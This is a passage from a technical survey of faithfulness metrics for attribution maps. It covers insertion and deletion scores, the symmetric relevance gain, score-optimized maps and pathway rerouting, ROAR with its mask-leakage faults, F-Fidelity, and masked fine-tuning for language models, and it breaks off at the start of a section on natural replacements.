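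Deletion and insertion scores take little compute, so it is practical to repeat a test under many settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) give a reason to do so in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They treated the choice of evaluation settings as an attack and found that innocent-looking changes could alter the outcome a great deal, across several data sets, models and explanation methods. They propose ranking methods across many settings, so that nobody can win by choosing a convenient one. Somebody still has to choose the settings, though, and a ranking based on five constant colours and one kind of noise will mostly reflect the constant colours.

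### Why subtraction should help

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score can remove some of the out-of-distribution effect, at least when both scores use the same fill. In the goldfish example, suppose the strange look of partly erased images lowers the output by an extra 0.05 when one patch is missing and 0.10 when two or three are missing, regardless of which patches they are. The deletion score then falls from 0.3125 to 0.25, which makes the map look better, while the insertion score falls from 0.675 to 0.6125, which makes it look worse. The difference between the scores stays at 0.3625.

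Blücher and colleagues build their symmetric relevance gain on this idea. Let $D$ be the deletion score, $L$ the area when the least relevant features go first, and $R$ the random-order control. Then

$$\text{SRG}=(R-D)+(L-R)=L-D$$

With a single fill, $L$ is the insertion score, so the sum of the two gains is insertion minus deletion. A random map scores zero on average under any fill. The two gains also show why each score is unreliable alone. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the deletion gain $R-D$ can't exceed $R$, and the other gain, $L-R$, can't exceed $1-R$. A harsh fill makes $R$ small, which leaves deletion little room to separate good maps from bad ones. A gentle fill makes $R$ large, which limits the other gain instead. The sum can reach 1 in either case.

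Their measurements fit this account. They scored six attribution methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photographs under 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet50. The gaps between the methods' curves grew with $R$ when the most relevant features were removed first (correlation 0.88) and shrank with $R$ when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92). Across the 40 set-ups, removing the most relevant features first produced 17 different rankings, removing the least relevant first produced 23, and the symmetric score produced only 7. Those 7 differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking.

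The scores also became steadier. One of the six methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output back through the network and divides it among the features. Across the 40 set-ups, the standard deviation of its gain was about 0.11 for either order alone and 0.02 for the symmetric score.

Blücher and colleagues also checked whether a method wins because it uses the same fill as the test. They computed Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same fill scored 0.47, and those computed with the data set's mean colour scored 0.40. LRP, the best of the other methods, scored 0.35. Matching the fill helped, but Shapley values outscored LRP even without it.

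Subtraction cancels only damage that is the same for both removal orders. If blacking out an unimportant patch creates a harsher edge than blacking out an important one, the difference between the curves still contains that effect. An output also can't fall below zero, so when a few black squares anywhere ruin the prediction, both curves fall to about zero and differ little.

This consistency only partly held in the larger tests by Picard and colleagues. They probably compared methods that were closer in performance, whose order is easier to reverse, and they used some fills, such as noise, that Blücher and colleagues did not try. The symmetric score therefore looks like an improvement over either score alone, but the choice of fill still matters. Stable rankings could also be consistently wrong.

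### Searching for the map with the best score

If insertion and deletion scores measure faithfulness, it makes sense to look for the map that scores best on them. Ra-NEM, a method by Møller and colleagues, trains a second network to produce such maps. The insertion area $A$ averages the output over every number $k$ of features kept, so a map scores well if its top $k$ features preserve the output for a typical $k$. For each training image, Ra-NEM therefore draws several values of $k$, keeps the top $k$ pixels, fills the rest with zero, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to raise the output for the original class. A hard cut-off at rank $k$ has no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM computes the updates with a smooth approximation of it.

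A single ranking can give the best subset of features at every size only if the best $k$ features are always among the best $k+1$. This property, which Møller and colleagues call monotonicity, holds for additive models. They prove that when it holds, the ranking with the largest area gives the best subset of every size.

Language can easily violate monotonicity. Suppose a review classifier sees the words "fine", "not" and "bad". It outputs 0.6 for "fine" alone and 0 for "not" or "bad" alone. For pairs, it outputs 0.9 for "not bad", 0.6 for "fine" with "not", and 0.3 for "fine" with "bad". The best single word is "fine", but the best pair leaves it out. The ranking with the largest insertion area is "fine", "not", "bad", which never tests "not bad" on its own. Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many models, but reply that anyone who draws a single map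 of relative importance already assumes it. That is fair, but it makes the assumption a limit of attribution maps as well as of the score.

They also bound the error from computing only some points on the curve. If $\hat A$ is the average of $m$ steps drawn at random from $n$, and the outputs on the curve range from $a$ to $b$, then

$$P\big(|\hat A-A|>t\big)\le 2\exp\left(\frac{-2mt^2}{\left(1-\frac{m-1}{n}\right)(b-a)^2}\right)$$

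The paper omits the square on $b-a$, which is harmless for probabilities, whose range is at most 1, but makes the bound too tight for outputs with a wider range. For a 224 × 224 image, about 185 random steps put the estimate within 0.1 of the true area with 95% confidence. Reducing the error to 0.01, close to the gaps between some published methods, would take about 13,500 steps. These are worst-case figures for one image, and evenly spaced steps on a smooth curve need far fewer. The bound supports the claim that the scores take little compute, but it is irrelevant to whether they measure faithfulness.

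Ra-NEM scored well on the measure it optimizes. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three of the networks and fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. Once trained, it was about 3,000 times faster than RISE.

These scores use the common mixture of fills, with blur for insertion and zero for deletion. Møller and colleagues then varied the fill for three methods on one network, ConvNeXt. The first three columns use the same fill for both curves, and the last uses the mixture.

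| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Blur for insertion, zero for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

They conclude that the scores depend on the fill but the ranking appears stable. The ranking is stable across the three single fills, but Integrated Gradients overtakes RISE under the mixture. If all four columns come from the same images, the scores for the opposite mixture can be calculated as 0.212 for RISE and 0.019 for Integrated Gradients. The usual pairing of blur and zero happens to favor Integrated Gradients on this network.

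Using different fills for deletion and insertion is risky, by the same argument used for the symmetric score. Each fill has its own random-order control, and different controls don't cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Anyone who subtracts the scores should use the same fill for both, or at least subtract each fill's control from its score first.

### Top scores from a different computation

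In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) also optimized the insertion curve, but to find out what a very high score might hide. For each image, their method fits five nested, semi-transparent masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the picture, adjusting each to raise the output for the original class. It then averages the five masks into one attribution map.

These maps had the highest insertion scores in every setting Zhang and McMillan tried. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the maps scored 0.849, while the best established method scored 0.566. But the maps were fragmented into small patches, and an experiment with black images gave a stronger reason for suspicion. Zhang and McMillan started from an entirely black picture and optimized a mask towards each of the 999 classes that the model did not already predict. On ResNet50, the finished mask produced the target class 97.1%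 of the time. The picture contained no object, so the pattern made by blending black with the replacement colour was enough to trigger the class.

That experiment shows what the optimizer can do, but not that it does the same on real photographs. Zhang and McMillan therefore measured whether the high scores depended on the internal features behind the original prediction. They call it pathway rerouting when an altered image recovers the original output through other features. Their test works as follows:

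1. Run the model on the original image. In its last block of feature channels, set to zero the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most.
2. Repeat until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. The zeroed channels form the set $S$.
3. Compute the insertion score $A$ as usual, then compute it again with the channels in $S$ held at zero. Call the second score $A_{-S}$.

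The ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

A low $\rho$ means the score depends on channels that supported the original prediction. For the optimized maps, $\rho$ was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, so about four fifths of the score remained. For established methods, it was between 0.33 and 0.46. Zeroing the same number of random channels on VGG16 left every method's score almost unchanged, so the number of zeroed channels does not explain the drop.

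The procedure stops once the probability has halved, so other supporting channels may remain, and the optimized maps could be amplifying them. Zhang and McMillan partly addressed this by continuing until a quarter of the original probability was left. On VGG16, the optimized maps still had a $\rho$ of 0.726, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for the other methods. That makes rerouting the more likely explanation, though zeroing channels can also put a network into an unnatural state.

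Results on the second internal measure, which compares activations at the last feature block, are less clear. The optimized maps produced activations much further from the original ones by squared error than any comparison method did. But by cosine similarity, which compares only direction, Integrated Gradients produced activations further from the original ones than the optimized maps did on both networks.

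#### Filtering the gradients

Zhang and McMillan propose a filter called ClipGrad to prevent rerouting. During backpropagation, it sets to zero any part of the gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. A looser version blocks only updates that would switch on units that were inactive on the original image. Neither version changes the model's weights.

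The results below are for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Both curves use the same fill, so their difference is also the symmetric score.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | ρ | Black images reaching the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, no filter | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| Optimized, strict filter | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| Optimized, looser filter | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.533 | 0.458 | 0.1% |
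| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.433 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.382 | not tested |

With the strict filter, the insertion score fell most of the way to Grad-CAM's, and $\rho$ returned to the ordinary range. The unfiltered maps had the worst deletion score in the table, which gave some warning. But they still ranked first on insertion minus deletion in three of the four combinations of data set and network that Zhang and McMillan tested. The symmetric score can therefore give stable rankings and still be open to exploitation.

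Changing the fill did not remove the problem either. On 500 images with VGG16, the unfiltered maps beat the strictly filtered ones by 0.194 with a zero fill and by 0.260 with blur. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that more natural replacements, which they did not test, might limit rerouting.

$\rho$ is also not enough by itself. A third version of the filter blocks only updates that push an activation down when it is already at or below its original value. On VGG16, its $\rho$ of 0.424 looked ordinary, but it still turned 95.2% of black images into the requested class. On a vision transformer, where the test removes image patches instead of channels, the unfiltered maps had a $\rho$ of 0.453, slightly below the 0.462 and 0.467 of two established methods. The black-image test did separate the maps on that network, where the unfiltered version turned 99.5% of black images into the requested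 class and the filtered version turned 0.1%.

A defender of insertion can reply that these maps were built to exploit the score, and that ordinary methods show no comparable rerouting. This is a reasonable answer when comparing Grad-CAM with RISE, but a weaker one for methods trained on the score, such as Ra-NEM. Ra-NEM probably has less room to invent patterns, because one network has to produce the masks for every image and those masks either keep a pixel or replace it. But Møller and colleagues did not measure $\rho$ or try black images, so a high score for Ra-NEM is harder to interpret than the same score for a method not trained on it.

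The disagreement also depends on what insertion is meant to establish. A rerouted map passes if insertion only has to find pixels sufficient to produce the output, but it may fail, even with a near-perfect curve, if insertion has to find the pixels behind the original prediction. Even under the stricter standard, $\rho$ can only compare maps, because every partly filled image changes the model's internal state somewhat and Zhang and McMillan give no threshold at which the change becomes unacceptable.

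### Size of the scores, confidence and mask area

Some limits remain even if everyone agrees on the fill and nobody optimizes the score. One is that the scores depend only on how a map ranks regions, so a map that rates the goldfish's head three times as important as its body scores the same as one that rates it barely more important. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding measures that use the actual attribution values. Sparsity is the map's maximum divided by its mean after rescaling to between 0 and 1, so a tightly focused map scores high. Deletion correlation compares each region's attribution value with the change in output when that region is removed, and insertion correlation does the same as regions are restored. On bird photographs with a ResNet50, deletion correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 across six methods, with RISE highest. Insertion correlation was slightly negative for all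 six.

That contrast may come partly from the shape of the curves. Deletion often causes the largest drops in the output early, when the attribution scores are also highest. Insertion may barely change the output until enough of the object is visible, and by then the attribution scores are lower. Both correlations therefore depend on the order in which the test removes or adds parts of the image, as well as on the accuracy of the map's values.

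#### Confident models get higher areas

Deletion and insertion scores also depend on how confident the model was to begin with. Nourelahi and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. The adversarially trained networks were much less confident. The adversarially trained ResNet50 had a mean confidence of 0.56 on correctly classified images, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary version.

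The rank correlation between confidence and deletion score was 0.88 across network means and 0.78 across individual images. The less confident networks consistently scored better on deletion and worse on insertion, although their maps may not have differed in quality. For example, two GoogLeNets produced similar-looking maps for a photograph of a pay phone, but deletion favoured the map from the adversarially trained network and insertion favoured the other.

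If a second model gives exactly half the output at every step of the goldfish curves, its deletion score falls from 0.3125 to 0.156 and its insertion score from 0.675 to 0.338. The lower deletion score looks like an improvement and the lower insertion score like a decline, but the ranking of patches is equally good for both models. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't help, because the difference also halves, from 0.3625 to 0.181.

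Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using the scores to compare models whose confidence differs. Dividing each curve by its starting output partly fixes this, and gives both models in the example a deletion score of 0.347. Gomez and colleagues divide by the curve's maximum instead, which gives the same result unless the output rises above its starting value. Neither version makes all models comparable, because two models can respond differently to the same fill, and a probability close to 1 may hardly change until much of the evidence is gone.

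Comparing methods on one model is safer, since every method starts from the same output on each image. However, images that the model classifies with high confidence still carry more weight in an unnormalized average, so a method that does well on them can gain an advantage.

#### Large and small masks can score alike

A map can also highlight far too much and still score almost as well. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compared two maps of the same synthetic digit image. The highlighted pixels of either map were enough for a correct prediction, but one map also covered a large area that the model clearly did not need. Their insertion and deletion scores were nearly identical because the scores depend on how the map ranks pixels. If the useful pixels come first, how brightly the map marks the rest makes little difference.

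Singh and colleagues propose a score that penalizes maps for highlighting more of the image. They count a pixel as highlighted if its attribution is at or above a chosen threshold. The main part of the score rewards maps whose highlighted pixels preserve the prediction and whose remaining pixels do not. They then subtract the highlighted fraction of the image, so a map that highlights 40% of it loses 0.40.

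This separates the two digit maps, but it favors small explanations. A model that recognizes a beach from sand, sea and sky together may use most of the image, and a faithful map would then receive a large penalty. The result also depends on the threshold. Singh and colleagues suggest searching for the value that gives the highest final score for each model and data set.

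## The view that the model should first be trained on masked inputs

Training the model on inputs with missing features can teach it to treat the replacement value as missing data. A drop in its output should then reflect the lost information rather than the unfamiliar look of the masked image. Subtraction and normalization, by contrast, leave the model unchanged and correct the score afterwards.

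Training a model on masked inputs can greatly improve its accuracy on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of the intact images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. The same architecture trained from scratch on altered images reached 63.53% accuracy on such images. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, so most of the first model's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with altered images.

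### Remove and Retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a classifier on the original data, and compute an attribution map for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
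4. Repeat step 3 five times and average the results, because separately trained networks differ a little.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Low accuracy after retraining is good, because it means the map highlighted the pixels that a classifier needs. The result describes an attribution method across a whole dataset, not one map of one image. The procedure is also slow. Rong and colleagues timed it on small images at 3,903 seconds per attribution method, compared with 18 seconds for the same test without retraining.

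On three large sets of photographs, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the model. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the noisy maps.

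Results this bad for established methods could mean that the attribution maps are poor or that the test is flawed. Later work has found several faults in the test.

### Reading the class from the mask

Retraining teaches a model to handle missing pixels, but it also lets the model learn from where they are missing. Rong and colleagues separate the two effects using mutual information. $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and $I(A;B\,|\,D)$ measures the same reduction when $D$ is already known.

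Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. The information that $x'$ and $M$ together carry about $C$ is the same whichever of them we count first:

$$I(C;x')+I(C;M\,|\,x')=I(C;M)+I(C;x'\,|\,M)$$

Moving one term across gives the identity:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}}=\underbrace{I(C;x'\,|\,M)}_{\text{feature information}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}}-\underbrace{I(C;M\,|\,x')}_{\text{mitigating term}}$$

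The outcome limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be, but ROAR is supposed to measure only the feature information. The mitigating term is the information the mask would add to what the altered image already shows. With a fixed fill colour, the mask is visible in the image, so this term is zero and the mask information counts in full.

In the left-or-right-object task, suppose both sides are equally likely, the background gives no clue, and the map marks exactly the object. The class then has 1 bit of entropy. The mask alone reveals the class, so the mask information is 1 bit and the remaining pixels add no information about the class.

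| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigating term | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Undetectable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

The map is perfect in both rows, but with black fill ROAR gives it the worst possible score.

The leak is also large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on only the masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. They also showed that when the fill was a fixed colour, a small network could distinguish filled pixels from original ones almost perfectly, so the mitigating term was close to zero. A fill that blends in, such as their noisy linear imputation, makes the mask harder to detect.

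### Negative scores stay in the picture

Another fault is that ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores stay in the image longest. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the sign issue. A feature with a negative score lowered the output for the class, but it may still carry a lot of information about the class.

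The softmax function, which turns a network's raw class scores into probabilities, can produce negative attribution scores even on the object itself. Suppose a classifier gives "goldfish" a raw score of 2 and "shark" a raw score of 0 when the fin is hidden, so the probability of "goldfish" is 0.88. Showing the fin adds 0.5 to "goldfish" and 1.5 to "shark", which lowers the probability of "goldfish" to 0.73. A faithful map of that probability therefore gives the fin a negative score. ROAR then leaves the fin in the picture, where a new classifier can use it to recognize a fish.

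One of Hooker and colleagues' results supports this account. When they squared the basic maps, which discards the signs, the maps went from worse than random removal to slightly better than it. The gain was small, so signs are probably only part of the problem.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features, filling in the rest and then retraining, so that higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it barely distinguished between attribution methods. To save time, Cai and colleagues fine-tune the original model instead of training a new one. Their fastest version updates only the final classification layer, using 10% of the training images, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They pair the test that keeps top-ranked features with one that removes features in order of absolute score, and report the area between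 the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better.

| Data and model | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | not tested |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
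| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to score best on theoretical grounds, and they treat its wins as evidence that the new test works. When it failed on the Swin transformer, they looked for the fault in Integrated Gradients. Their explanation is plausible. For $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the line where the gradient is zero, so both features score zero although both affect the output. But the test is hard to prove wrong if they credit it when the expected method wins and blame the method when it loses. The fill also matched the reference input of Integrated Gradients, which is an advantage by the rule for linear models.

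Keeping features instead of removing them doesn't stop mask leakage either. The mask still raises accuracy, and high accuracy now counts in the map's favour, so a map could score well just because the kept features form a recognizable outline. Updating only the last layer should limit this, because the frozen layers can't learn to detect outlines.

### Blurring a map can improve its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the explanation method, $X$ for the input and $A$ for the attribution map. If someone turns $A$ into a new map $\tilde A$ without looking at the model or the data, then

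$$I(Z;\tilde A\,|\,X)\le I(Z;A\,|\,X)$$

A blurred map therefore can't contain more information about the model than the original. If blurring improves the ROAR score, the improvement comes from something else.

A two-feature example proves that processing an attribution map can improve its ROAR score while removing its dependence on the model. Each feature is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first feature. The original map marks feature 1 or feature 2 as more important, depending on $Z$, which describes the model, and the test removes the marked feature. A retrained classifier can then reach 75% accuracy, because half of the inputs still contain feature 1. If the map is processed so that it always marks feature 1, accuracy drops to 50%, a perfect ROAR score, although the map no longer depends on the model.

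Song and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to nine kinds of attribution map and measured ROAR scores on three image data sets at three removal levels. The blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that replaces each value in the map with the highest value nearby improved it in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

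The inequality concerns the information in a map, which is not the same as the map's accuracy. Reversing a map's ranking preserves all of its information but can turn the best map into the worst. Blurring adds no information, but it could still make a ranking more accurate by averaging out noise, so an improved score after blurring is not necessarily a mistake.

A comparison of two random controls, neither of which uses any information about the model, is harder to dismiss. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, and then retrained the model. With half of the image removed, accuracy was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%.

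A retrained network can presumably infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't infer a large missing block. Without retraining, removing scattered pixels did surprising damage. Retraining seems to replace a bias toward speckled maps with a bias toward solid ones. This may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. A fairer control for a map made of solid patches would be random patches of similar size.

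A NeurIPS peer reviewer of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suspected a bias of this kind before publication and asked for a test with coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's. The reviews are on the paper's NeurIPS page.

### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on random masks

ROAR trains on masks that come from the explanations, and this is what lets the class leak in. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, train on random masks instead. Let $n$ be the number of features, $s$ the number of top-ranked features that count as the explanation, and $\beta$ the largest fraction of the input that the test may remove. The procedure is as follows:

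1. Copy the classifier $f$, and fine-tune the copy $f_r$ on training inputs in which a random selection of up to $\beta n$ features is missing.
2. Compute the attribution map for a test input and take its top $s$ features.
3. Remove a random fraction $\alpha$ of those $s$ features, but never more than $\beta n$ in total. Check whether $f_r$ still gives the right class.
4. Repeat step 3 with new random draws, 50 by default, and average the results.
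5. Do the same with the other $n-s$ features.

Fine-tuning minimizes the usual classification loss $\ell$ on the masked inputs, where $P_\beta$ is a random mask with a 1 for each removed feature:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_r(x-P_\beta\odot x),\,y\big)\big]$$

The limit on removal changes the fraction $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha^+=\min\Big(\alpha,\frac{\beta n}{s}\Big)\qquad \alpha^-=\min\Big(\alpha,\frac{\beta n}{n-s}\Big)$$

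The two scores are drops in accuracy over the test set $T$:

$$\text{FFid}^{\pm}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f_r(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(f_r(\chi^{\pm}(x_i))=y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\chi^+$ removes a random fraction $\alpha^+$ of the top $s$ features, $\chi^-$ removes a random fraction $\alpha^-$ of the rest, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. A good map has a high $\text{FFid}^+$ and a low $\text{FFid}^-$. With the default settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the test can remove at most 102 pixels from an image of 1,024. An explanation of 100 pixels loses 50 at a time, while one of 512 pixels loses 102 instead of 256.

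Random masks are unrelated to the class, so training on them doesn't teach the copy to infer the class from a mask's shape. The same fine-tuned copy can also be used to evaluate every attribution method. For two methods on the same data, Zheng and colleagues needed 4,026 seconds in total, compared with 7,378 for ROAR. They also tested F-Fidelity on deliberately degraded maps, with mostly good results.

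Fine-tuning did make the model tolerant of missing pixels. When a random 10% of pixels were removed, the accuracy of a ResNet for CIFAR-100 fell from 73.23% to 41.81%, while that of the fine-tuned copy fell only from 73.10% to 72.97%. But the test removes pixels from the explanation's region, while the training masks were spread over the whole image. If the explanation has 204 pixels, the test removes half of them, whereas training removed at most about a tenth of the pixels in a typical region. Limiting the total number of pixels removed therefore doesn't guarantee that the copy has seen similar masks in training.

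#### Recovering the size of the explanation

Researchers seldom know how many features an explanation should include. Zheng and colleagues prove that $\text{FFid}^+$ can be used to find this number under idealized conditions. They assume that features fall into tiers of importance, that features within a tier are interchangeable, and that the map ranks every top-tier feature above the rest.

In a 1,000-pixel image where the 200 pixels of a digit form the top tier, the test may remove at most 50 pixels when $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$.

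| Assumed explanation size $s$ | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels removed | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Digit pixels among them, on average | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 |

$\text{FFid}^+$ rises until the test reaches its limit at $s=100$, then stays level as long as every removed pixel belongs to the digit. It starts to fall at $s=200$, the true size, because larger selections include background pixels. With a larger $\beta$, the limit can come after the true size, so Zheng and colleagues vary $\beta$ to tell the two points apart.

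Experiments confirmed the pattern on coloured images of digits, where the digit covered 10% to 25% of the picture, though the measured curves bend smoothly where the theory predicts corners. The method finds the size of an explanation only when the attribution map already ranks the features correctly. With a poor map, the curve may turn somewhere else or not at all, and the score alone does not show which has happened.

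### Masked fine-tuning for language models

Language models such as RoBERTa are trained to fill in masked words, so they have a symbol for a missing word. But that training masks only about 15% of the words, and ordinary fine-tuning for a task may remove their ability to handle the symbol. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, therefore leave half of each training batch intact. In the other half, they mask a random share of each text's words, between 0% and 100%.

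Training on masked inputs did not reduce average performance on intact texts across 16 data sets, although it took roughly twice as many passes and was sometimes unstable on two synthetic tasks. When every word was masked, models without this training did worse than a rule that always predicts the most common class. Zheng and colleagues found that light masking reduces text models' performance only slightly. One film-review classifier's score fell from 82.45% to 79.82% with 10% of the words missing. Whether a model needs this training therefore seems to depend on how much of the text the test removes.

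Masks that follow an explanation are not random, so Madsen and colleagues check whether the model finds them familiar. They use a statistical test called MaSF:

1. Run the model on randomly masked validation texts, and record the distribution of each internal value.
2. Mask a test text according to the explanation, and calculate how extreme each of its internal values is.
3. Combine the results into one p-value. A low value means that the text is out-of-distribution.

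Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed this test consistently. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that passing is not proof, because it means only that the test found no difference.

To compute their faithfulness score, they mask the 10% of words ranked most important, recompute the attribution map, mask the next 10%, and repeat. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On film-review sentences, leave-one-out (occlusion of single words) scored 51.6, Integrated Gradients 31.8, the size of the gradient 12.2, and gradient times input −3.7. A search for the masking order with the best score reached 56.4.

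Madsen and colleagues attribute the masking methods' lead to the model's new ability to handle masks. That is reasonable, but these methods also use the same replacement as the test, which helps them with any model. The search optimizes the score directly, so the warning about maps built to score well also applies to it.

### Whether it is still the same model

The main objection to this view is that people want an explanation of the model they have, but the test examines a different one. A second reviewer on the NeurIPS page raised this against ROAR in 2019, with the example of a digit classifier that uses only decoy marks in the corners of the image. A faithful map exposes this bug by highlighting the corners. When ROAR removes them and retrains, the new classifier learns to use the digits and accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

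The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support ROAR has the same problem. They generated points with 16 features,

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the sign of $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ is a disturbance that affects all the features, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero. They fitted a linear model and removed the other twelve features first, which they regard as the worst possible order. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the twelve were gone. Hooker and colleagues concluded that only ROAR had recognized the bad ranking.

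However, the least-squares weights for this problem are proportional to

$$a-\frac{a\cdot d}{|d|^2+0.01}\,d$$

so the twelve features generally have nonzero weights. The model uses them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. It really did depend on them, and the quick fall in its accuracy was correct. ROAR correctly answered a different question, namely which features a newly trained model needs to predict the label.

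Hooker and colleagues accept that the model they evaluate is not the one being explained, but reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is fair, since the same architecture trained on the same data will often use similar features. They also say that if accuracy holds steady, either the pixels were useless or other pixels contain the same information. A good ROAR score is therefore some evidence for an attribution map. A bad score is weak evidence against one, and so is their best-known finding that common methods do worse than random removal, because it consists of bad scores.

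Fine-tuning gives a better reply because it starts from the original weights. The available measurements are mostly of accuracy on intact inputs:

| Data and model | Original | After fine-tuning on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.23% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 50.25% | 46.91% |
| Boiler sensor readings, LSTM | 80.14% | 77.22% |
| Boiler sensor readings, convolutional network | 82.22% | 86.39% |
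| Film reviews, LSTM | 82.45% | 82.68% |
| Film reviews, transformer | 80.85% | 80.73% |

Accuracy barely changed in three of the six cases and moved by about three or four points in the others. A model can also keep the same accuracy while relying on different features. For example, a classifier that relied on the corner marks could learn to use the digits during fine-tuning, because random masks sometimes hide the marks, and its accuracy on intact images might not change.

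Zheng and colleagues also compared the individual predictions of the ResNet and its fine-tuned copy. The two models agreed on most intact images, and their agreement on masked images fell as $\beta$ grew. The fine-tuning is meant to change some predictions on masked images, so the agreement on intact images is the more useful figure. Grad-CAM maps of the two models looked similar in a few examples, but a numerical comparison over many images would be more convincing. The fine-tuning was not especially fast, taking 2,925 seconds for 100 passes through the training data, about as long as one ROAR retraining.

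Updating only the last layer, as Cai and colleagues do, restricts the change much more. The frozen layers extract the same features as before, and only the weighting of those features can change. But unfamiliar inputs can also disturb the frozen layers, so this version provides only some of the protection that retraining was meant to provide.

Madsen and colleagues avoid the objection by deploying the same model they test. Masked fine-tuning is part of its normal training, so there is no second model. This works for developers willing to train their model that way from the start, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

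## The view that removed features need more natural replacements

A test can replace removed features with values that keep the input similar to the model's training data. The output should then change only because information was removed. This method doesn't require retraining the model to handle altered inputs, so it suits an auditor who has to explain a model already in use. But a replacement can also look natural because it contains some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove.

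### Filling a pixel from its neighbours

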